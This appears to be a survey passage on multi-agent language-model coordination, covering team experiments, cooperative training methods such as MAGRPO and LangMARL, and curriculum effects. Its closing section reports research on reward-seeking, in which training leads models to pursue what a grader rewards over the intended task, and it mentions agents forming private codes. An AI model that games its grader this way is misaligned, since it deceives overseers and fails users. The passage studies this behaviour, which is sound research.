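Anthropic tested how well agents coordinate on a single large product by having groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. The agents had a forum and a shared code repository, where they proposed changes that someone then had to merge into the main version. Each group of 80 Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents opened around 900 proposals but merged few of them, often because the proposals conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, mainly by keeping to their own files and barely working together. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the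 same files and still merged most of their changes. All the finished games were bad, including those from groups that merged most of their changes.

### Teams that beat independent agents

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that communication can help. In the study, teams of identical Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents played ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games whose rules, goals and controls they had to discover. Teammates posted findings, failures and scores in a shared directory. Nobody assigned roles, but each agent had to claim an approach that differed from the others' and was supposed to adopt a teammate's only after seeing a clearly better result.

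The researchers compared each team with the best of several agents working separately. If $s$ of $n$ solo attempts succeed, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts drawn from them is a success is

$$1-\binom{n-s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

In one game, a lone agent succeeded in 6 of 64 attempts, which gives five separate agents a 40% chance. Teams of five solved it every time. In another game, all 64 solo attempts failed, but teams of five succeeded in 65% of theirs. Averaged over 25 games, the results were:

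| Number of agents | Working separately | Communicating | Separate agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

A communicating team therefore did at least as well as four times as many agents working separately. The rates are low, however, and the entire 8% comes from four games that teams of five solved half the time on average. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed easily on the benchmark. A strong enough model may not need a team for such a task, as Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) suggest in their title, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

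Communication also helped in longer projects with newer or larger models. Four Claude Opus 4.6 agents scored 0.922 on a problem of packing shapes into a small rectangle, compared with 0.893 for the best solo run. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits while keeping it at least 99.4% accurate. They reached 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best agent working separately and 2,461 for the best human solution.

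Because they communicated, the teams in ARC-AGI-3 used about twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents. Separate agents did better when the token budget was small, but they would have needed almost five times as many tokens as a team of five used to match its performance.

Anthropic found a less clear benefit when 45 Mythos Preview agents searched software for security flaws together. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. But the separate agents had instructions to search only the core code, and about half of the flaws the team found were outside it. Within the core code, both groups found about the same number of flaws per token.

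### What the successful teams had in common

Sonnet 4.6 agents had a shared workspace both in Anthropic's fantasy-game project, where they coordinated badly, and in ARC-AGI-3, where they gained a lot from each other, so the workspace alone doesn't explain the difference. In ARC-AGI-3, a confused teammate did limited damage because one agent could finish the game for the whole team, but the fantasy game required many agents' code to work together.

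Clear feedback seems more important. An ARC-AGI-3 agent knows when a teammate has passed a level, and an agent packing shapes can compare scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks where intermediate results are harder to rank, Park and colleagues found that pairs that communicated did no better than two separate attempts. Feedback also helps agents form conventions. Grok 4.1 Fast lost points on average in a single round of the cat-and-dog game but scored nearly 96 over ten rounds of the version that let it learn from results. In AgentWorld, agents with a human-written plan but no chat did slightly worse than agents with neither, probably because they couldn't check on their teammates or fix the plan when something went wrong.

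The evidence on assigned roles is mixed. In the fantasy-game project, it made little difference whether the prompt named specialist teams, put one agent in charge as chief executive or left the agents to organise themselves. In AgentWorld, removing information about different roles reduced Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 54% to 46% on a subset of 35 tasks. Roles may matter more in AgentWorld because its agents have different abilities, so a smith needs to know who can mine.

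Using identical models helps when agents need to make the same choice. Gemini 3 Pro worked well with itself in the cat-and-dog game because both copies read the light as "cat". In the mazes, identical partners also disagreed less often than different ones. But using identical models can cause problems when agents need to do different things. In an early version of the fantasy-game project, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another Anthropic experiment, agents sharing a limited computer system all flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Park and colleagues reduced this kind of duplication by making agents claim different approaches and using a lock to prevent two agents from taking the same slot.

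Coordination is harder when agents must act at the same time, because neither can wait to see what the other does. Hayler and colleagues tested this with two games. In the first, two agents have to pass each other in a tunnel with a narrow section. If both enter it at once, they stay where they are and lose a point for the extra turn. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast almost never failed badly, because they could try again. In the second, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn, with a penalty of 1,000 points. GPT-5.2 failed in 10% of these games and Grok in 14%. The coordination-friendly definition raised Grok's average score from −150 to −16 but also raised its failure rate to 30%. It made both agents more cautious, so they often stood at the edge, each waiting for the other to go first.

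## Cooperation training for language models

Current language models also learn from reward, so "reinforcement learning against language models" is an imperfect contrast. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a standard stage of training after pretraining that uses a fast-growing amount of computing power. The Gemini and GPT models that played ALEM had therefore almost certainly already learned from a great deal of reward. The reinforcement-learning agents in that comparison lacked pretraining on text and practice on many kinds of task. DeepMind's AdA became flexible through practice on billions of tasks without any pretraining on text, so some of the language models' advantage may come from the breadth of their training.

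Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that developers train most language models separately and don't specifically optimise them for coordination. Training them to cooperate is an obvious response to their failures, but it could make them transfer poorly to new tasks, as earlier reinforcement-learning agents did. A little extra training in one kitchen made CEC agents much worse in others.

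### Scoring the team together

Liu and colleagues' method, MAGRPO, adapts a popular algorithm for training a single language model. It works like this:

1. The algorithm picks a task and gives each model its own prompt.
2. Each model writes several responses. The first response from every model forms one joint answer, the second from every model forms another, and so on.
3. A shared reward function scores each joint answer.
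4. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score. The difference is the joint answer's "advantage".
5. Each model becomes more likely to repeat what it wrote for joint answers with a positive advantage, and less likely to repeat the rest.

With $G$ joint answers, where $R^{(g)}$ is the score of answer $g$, the advantage and the objective for model $i$ are

$$A^{(g)}=R^{(g)}-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}R^{(k)}, \qquad J(\theta_i)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}A^{(g)}\log \pi_{\theta_i}\big(a_i^{(g)}\mid h_i^{(g)}\big)\right]$$

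Here $\theta_i$ denotes the model's weights, $a_i^{(g)}$ its own response, and $h_i^{(g)}$ what it had seen before responding. If a task takes several turns, $R^{(g)}$ is the sum of the scores from the current turn onward.

Suppose one model writes a helper function, another writes the main function, and the four joint answers have these invented scores:

| Helper function | Main function | Score | Advantage |
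|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Uses the helper correctly | 4 | +2 |
| Correct | Uses the helper wrongly | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Works around the helper | 3 | +1 |
| Wrong | Relies on the helper | 0 | −2 |

The average score is 2. Both models receive the same advantage for each answer, so the update makes the correct helper function in the second row less likely and the wrong one in the third more likely. But correct helper functions have an average advantage of +0.5 and wrong ones −0.5, so over many samples the helper model should still learn to write correct functions.

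Many methods for training language models penalise drift from the original model. Liu and colleagues set this penalty to zero to allow larger changes. This may help the models learn to cooperate, but it also removes a safeguard for their existing abilities.

### Writing and coding in pairs

In one writing task, two Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters each summarised the same online post, one briefly and the other in detail. The trained pair earned 94.5% of the possible reward, compared with 36.7% for a single model of similar total size and less than 25% for untrained pairs. In another task, the two models wrote different parts of a scientific paper's introduction from its abstract. The trained pair earned 93.1%, but an untrained pair whose models wrote one after the other earned 87.7%.

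These scores are weak evidence of the quality of the writing. The reward measured the lengths of the two texts, the overlap in their vocabulary and the number of transition words, but didn't check whether a summary was accurate. The trained pair wrote three times as fast as the single model, but an untrained pair working in parallel was nearly as fast, so most of the gain in speed came from using two small models at once.

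The coding results are more informative because the reward was based partly on running the code. Without communicating, one 3-billion-parameter model wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function. They earned a bonus if the main function used the helper properly. The problems came from HumanEval, a standard coding test, and CoopHumanEval, whose problems are easier to divide. In the two-turn version, the models received error reports and tried again.

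| Method | Tests passed, HumanEval | Tests passed, CoopHumanEval | Cooperation score, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single 7-billion-parameter model | 64.8% | 63.4% | – |
| Untrained pair in parallel | 42.5% | 40.1% | 22.7% |
| Untrained pair in sequence | 56.4% | 55.2% | 35.1% |
| MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6% | 71.2% | 83.4% |
| MAGRPO, two turns | 68.4% | 75.0% | 84.9% |

Training greatly improved cooperation, but on HumanEval the one-turn pair still passed slightly fewer tests than the single model. Liu and colleagues attribute this to some HumanEval problems being hard to divide, such as finding the length of a string. The pair did better than the single model on the problems that suited teamwork.

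In an earlier version of the paper, under the same title, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report holding back 8 of every 33 problems for testing. On the held-back HumanEval problems, training raised the pair's first-attempt success rate from 42.5% to 54.8%. The same sort of training raised a single 3-billion-parameter model's rate from 38.7% to only 45.1%. The pair's learning therefore carried over to new coding problems, at least those of the same general kind.

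Liu and colleagues didn't test the writers on code, the coders on another kind of job, or either model with a partner from a different training run. The last test would be especially useful because the coding pairs developed their own divisions of labour. In some pairs, the helper did the real work and the main function added a backup, while in others the main model split up the problem and left part of it to the helper. A main model trained with a helper that did the real work might do badly with one trained to do only the part it was given.

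*MARSHAL (2025)* also trains language models with other agents, but by self-play in games. This could give them practice in reasoning about another player, which many jobs require. However, two copies of a language model could settle on a private code, as two Hanabi agents can, so gains measured only in self-play would be weak evidence of better teamwork.

Changing a model's weights doesn't have to destroy its breadth, as the fine-tuned vision-language models in the pursuit game showed. But those models learned by imitation, so this result may not apply to MAGRPO.

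### Written feedback in place of new weights

A team can also learn without any change to its models' weights. *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a written policy, a set of instructions that it reads before acting. After several games, a language model reads the full record and assesses how each agent's actions helped or hurt the team. Another call to a language model turns each assessment into a suggested change to the agent's instructions. The system then merges the suggestions from the different games and rewrites the instructions.

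Individual written assessments address the problem in the table of helper functions, because they can record that the helper was correct but its partner called it wrongly. Performance dropped when Yao and colleagues replaced these assessments with the same feedback for all the agents.

With GPT-4o-mini playing Overcooked, LangMARL averaged 149 in Forced Coordination after five rounds of rewriting, compared with 73 for simple step-by-step prompting and 139 for the best competing method. In Counter Circuit, the corresponding scores were 78, 40 and 69. Gessler and colleagues' ordinary self-play agents scored higher than LangMARL in all five kitchens, but the comparison is rough because the set-ups differed.

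People can read a written policy, and deleting it restores the original agent exactly. However, an instruction such as "leave onions on the middle counter" is as specific to one kitchen as a habit stored in a network's weights. Yao and colleagues varied the language model and the number of agents, but the range of tasks an agent can handle depends more on whether its instructions still help when the task changes.

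### When lessons from games backfire

A poorly designed curriculum can also make an agent less cooperative. Madmoun and Lahlou (2026), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tried to prepare language models for a difficult game by having them play easier ones first, but the models' payoffs in the final game fell by 27.4%.

The final game lasted ten rounds. Four players chose how many tokens to put into a common pot, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before they shared it equally. Each token in the pot produced 1.6 tokens for the group but returned only 0.4 to the player who contributed it. Players could also give up one token to take three from another player, so they could punish freeloaders.

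The preparation consisted of two versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a short game with a common pot, each lasting three rounds. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons, which the researchers added to the players' prompts. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in an earlier version of the paper, give the average payoffs:

| Preparation for the final game | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
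| The short pot game, with lessons | 199.0 |
| All three games in random order, with lessons | 182.0 |
| All three games in the planned order, with lessons | 153.6 |
| The same games, with neutral advice | 251.1 |

The neutral advice consisted of remarks such as "Consider your options carefully". Players who received it did better than those with no preparation, so the problem was the content of the lessons. In a three-round prisoner's dilemma, a player who cares only about its own payoff has good reason to betray the others. The lessons reflected this, and the players applied them to a longer game in which punishment made cooperation more viable. One agent decided to defect from the first round because it expected everyone else to do so. This kind of pessimism appeared in 62% of the reasoning examined from players with the full set of lessons, and in less than 5% from those with neutral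 advice.

The exact size of the loss is uncertain. In a separate experiment, what appears to be the same final game, also played without preparation, gave an average payoff of only 184.4, which would make the loss about 17%. The difference between strategic and neutral lessons is still large enough to be convincing. But the four models were fairly old, and Madmoun and Lahlou acknowledge that starting with games that reward cooperation might have worked.

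### Teamwork strategies that transferred

Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, had much more success with written lessons. Their teams consisted of three different language models, which learned strategies for organising a discussion. A strategy specifies which models take part in each phase, what roles they have and what information they share. For example, the team might first list the conditions that any valid answer must meet, then check each proposed answer against them.

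One team learned from only 15 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. After each attempt, one member read the discussion and proposed changes to the strategy. If the team solved the problem with a new strategy, the researchers tested it on five others. They rejected strategies that contained facts or solution methods from a particular problem, then kept ten that worked well together. On a new problem, the team ran all ten strategies, and one member chose the final answer. Separately, a second team learned from 25 graduate-level science questions.

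The table shows how the strategies performed, without further changes, on tests the teams hadn't learned from. The middle column is a control in which one model played every role in the same strategies, using about the same total computation.

| Test | Best member alone | One model in every role | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 43.3% | 60.8% |
| AIME 2026 | 42.2% | 68.5% | 71.2% |
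| HMMT 2026, a harder mathematics competition | 26.3% | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| Physics problems | 71.1% | 68.4% | 77.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 79.7% | 84.0% | 82.4% |
| BBEH, logical reasoning | 45.3% | 53.3% | 56.0% |

The strategies clearly transferred, since the team beat its best member on every test. Using different models helped less consistently. The control tied with the team on HMMT, beat it on MMLU-Pro and came close on AIME 2026. In logical reasoning, three copies of one model following the same strategies scored 58.7%, higher than the mixed team.

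On the mathematics and physics tests, including new problems from AIME 2024, the team averaged 66.7%. A perfect judge choosing among the members' separate answers would have averaged 59.0%, so the discussions produced some correct answers that no member had found alone. On one HMMT problem, o3-mini had the right method but miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the result. Pappu and colleagues chose these older models because stronger ones would have left little room for improvement on several of the tests.

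Two differences probably explain why these lessons helped while those from the prisoner's dilemma did harm. First, Pappu and colleagues kept only strategies that had proved useful on other problems, while Madmoun and Lahlou passed on lessons without first testing them in another game. Second, Pappu and colleagues' strategies concern how to work together, and advice to check each step is useful in most mathematics problems, whereas whether to trust the other players depends much more on the particular game.

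But the team members stayed the same throughout, and some strategies depend on who they are. One is to give less weight to DeepSeek-V3 if its reasoning keeps diverging from the others'. If another model replaced DeepSeek-V3, the same strategy could suppress the best member of the team. The experiment is therefore good evidence of transfer to new problems but doesn't test transfer to new partners. All the tests also consist of questions with a definite answer, which is very different from two cooks sharing a kitchen.

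### Language models as teachers of small policies

Some researchers reverse the arrangement and use a language model to help train a small policy. In *YOLO-MARL* (Zhuang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a language model reads a description of a game and writes a short program that assigns a target to each agent. During training, agents receive a bonus for moves that fit their assigned targets and a penalty for moves that don't. The total reward is

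$$R=r+\sum_i \Delta r_i$$

where $r$ is the game's own reward and $\Delta r_i$ is the bonus or penalty for agent $i$.

Suppose two agents have to pick up food together, and the program sends both to an apple up and to the right. Moving up or right earns a bonus immediately, while the game gives no reward until both agents reach the apple and pick it up. In a game of this kind, such bonuses raised one algorithm's average score after 2 million steps from 0.38 to 0.78. A stronger algorithm reached 0.99 with or without the bonuses, but it learned faster with them, scoring 0.93 after 200,000 steps compared with 0.31 without them.

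Writing the program costs less than a dollar per game, and the finished policy is fast because it runs without the language model. But the policy lacks the language model's flexibility, so a new game requires another program and another round of training. When Zhuang and colleagues had the language model write the entire reward function, the agents learned almost nothing, so the game's own reward was still essential.

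Many reinforcement-learning methods train a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward a team will earn from its current situation. Researchers usually train a new critic for each set of tasks. In *MA-VLCM*, Shaik, Parameshwaran and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model as the critic. It makes its estimates from a written description of the task, an overhead video and data about each robot.

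The researchers trained the model on recordings of both good and bad performances by robots in a warehouse and on rough ground. They then measured how well it ranked unfamiliar recordings, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking. The better version, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 0.95 and 0.96 in the two settings under familiar conditions, and 0.86 and 0.93 when conditions changed, such as with different teams or new constraints. A version with 7 billion parameters was three times slower and ranked the recordings less accurately.

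Training with a critic like this could keep some of the large model's breadth and still produce a policy small enough for a robot. Shaik and colleagues have not yet used the critic to train a policy. Accurate rankings don't guarantee good training, because a learning policy may find situations that the critic wrongly rates highly. The policy would also need varied training of its own to cope with new tasks.

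### What varied training favours

More varied practice is the obvious way to keep reward training from making an agent narrow, but it can also spread unwanted behaviour. Soubki and colleagues analyse how this happens with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $z$ be 1 if a response has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w$ be the factor by which an update multiplies that response's probability. The average of $w$ is 1, and the trait's frequency changes by

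$$\Delta \bar z=\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)$$

Suppose half of a model's summaries exaggerate, and those summaries also happen to contain more transition words, which the reward counts. If an update multiplies the probability of the exaggerating summaries by 1.2 on average and that of the others by 0.8, the share that exaggerates rises from 50% to 60%, although the reward never measured exaggeration. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely matched the changes in language models during training.

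Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a related framework. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, because narrower strategies get less practice. For example, if an agent plays 10,000 games spread evenly over ten environments, it can practise a trick that works in only one of them for 1,000 games. With 1,000 environments, it can practise that trick for only ten games. In both cases, it can practise a strategy that works everywhere for all 10,000 games.

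This helps if the general strategy is to watch what a partner does, which is roughly what CEC agents learned when the squares kept moving. But working out what the grader rewards, and doing that instead of the intended task, also works almost everywhere. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which enough variety makes this kind of reward-seeking dominate, even if it is very rare at the start.

The evidence from real models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions leaned more toward what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with the open model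 Olmo 3 and found no such effect. The two models' training differed in many ways, so the conflicting results don't show whether variety was responsible. Both experiments also tested models individually. Training on many cooperative tasks might teach a model more about its partners, its grader, or both.
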